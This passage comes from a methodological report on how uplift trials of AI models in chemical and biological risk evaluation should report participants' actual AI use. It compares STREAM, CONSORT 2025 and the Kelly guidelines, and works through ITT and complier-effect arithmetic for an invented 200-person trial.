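McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, each with a minimum version and a full version. All 28 are for benchmarks, so a developer could meet every one without disclosing whether any participants in its uplift trial used the chatbot.

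Uplift trials appear in an appendix of "preliminary guidance", which combines remarks from interviews with provisional recommendations. These parts of the appendix concern adherence:

- Researchers should take steps to monitor non-adherence and contamination, for example by installing monitoring tools on participants' devices.
- They should generally report what they did to reduce both problems.
- It "may also be helpful" to describe notable cases and how they might have affected the results.

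The appendix also recommends disclosing participants' AI training and experience, which models they could use, and whether safeguards were on. All of this is advice, and the last item in the list is only a suggestion.

Many interviewees had seen participants in AI arms use the AI less than researchers expected, and some had seen participants rely on it so much that they forgot they could also search the web. But the appendix doesn't recommend reporting how many participants used the AI or how much they used it. Describing notable cases doesn't replace those figures, because a report could describe one control participant caught with a phone and leave readers unsure whether there were 20 more.

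McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold dangerous details if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in the published report. The number of participants who used AI is very unlikely to help an attacker, so developers have little reason to keep it secret. But their reports often omit even more basic details. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to tell from developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

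### Stricter models for reporting adherence

Medical researchers have a more exact standard. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should cover. For each arm, researchers should state how many people they assigned, how many received the intended treatment, how many they analysed, and how many were lost or excluded after assignment, with reasons. An item added in 2025 covers how each arm's treatment was delivered (including, where appropriate, how well participants adhered to it) and what other care each group received.

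These items need some adapting for an uplift trial. Tomasz, the invented participant, had a working account but never opened the chatbot, so the researchers must say whether they are counting access or use. In the control arm, the intended treatment is to work without AI. "Other care" would include any chatbot that the study didn't supply.

Kelly and colleagues come closest to what an uplift trial needs. Their 33 guidelines include logging AI use, defining compliance, making intention-to-treat the main analysis, and reporting the complier effect as a check. They also recommend that researchers list non-adoption in advance as a way the trial could fail, and track usage rates during the trial, with thresholds that trigger a review.

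The guidance's example of a compliance rule, using the assigned tool on more than 80 per cent of tasks, would make a poor definition of use for the complier formula, because it counts as non-users many people whom AI helped. The guidance also recommends estimating the complier effect in one place and the effect on people who actually used AI in another. The two are the same only if nobody in the control arm uses AI. Otherwise, the users in the AI arm include always-users, for whom the formula doesn't estimate an effect.

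Kelly and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether following their framework improves research. The evidence for CONSORT is encouraging but not conclusive. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely on 25 of 27 items, but those journals may have been more careful anyway.

### What a reader needs to calculate both effects

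In the simplest trial, where each person either succeeds or fails and either uses AI or doesn't, readers can calculate the ITT, the complier effect and its confidence interval from eight counts: the numbers of users and non-users who succeeded and failed in each arm. For the invented trial of 200 novices, the ITT is 9 points and the complier effect is 15, with a confidence interval of about −4 to 34 points that allows for chance variation in the rates of use. Neither STREAM nor CONSORT specifically calls for these eight counts, although readers could tally them if researchers published each participant's data.

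The table lists what a report should contain. The middle column comes from published guidance, and the last column adds items inferred from the complier formula and its assumptions.

| What to report | Recommended in a source | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of use | A definition of compliance or of treatment as planned, fixed in advance (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*; Kelly and colleagues) | The same definition for both arms, with results for "any use" |
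| Counts by arm | People assigned, treated as intended and analysed, with the outcome for each arm (Hopewell and colleagues) | AI users in each arm, with separate outcomes for users and non-users |
| Missing records | People with outcome data, and how the analysis handled missing data (Hopewell and colleagues) | People in each arm whose AI use is unknown, and what kinds of use the records would miss |
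| Exclusions | Numbers and reasons (Hopewell and colleagues; Kelly and colleagues) | AI use and outcome for everyone excluded |
| Analyses fixed in advance | The analysis plan, with later additions labelled (Hopewell and colleagues); ITT first, complier effect as a check (Kelly and colleagues) | The assumptions behind the complier effect, and the rates of hidden use to try |

The wet-laboratory trial published much of this information, while the biosecurity trials done at a computer published far less.

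Leaving out the excluded participants' outcomes can make even the ITT impossible to calculate. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial removed the ten AI users from the control arm and reported only that 15 of the remaining 90 succeeded. Any number of the ten might have succeeded, so the control arm's true success rate could be between 15 and 25 per cent and the ITT between 4 and 14 points. If the researchers also reported that five of the ten succeeded, readers could calculate the ITT as 9 points.

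Missing usage records are less misleading if researchers report how many are missing. Suppose the records of eight apparent non-users in the control arm were lost. The control arm would then have between 10 and 18 users, and the complier effect would be between 15 and 17.3 points. If the researchers counted the eight as non-users without saying so, readers would see only the 15-point estimate.

For a trial lasting several weeks, researchers also need to report use over time. If people adopt the AI late, as they did at Microsoft, readers who have only the final count of users would divide by far too large a number when estimating the effect per user.
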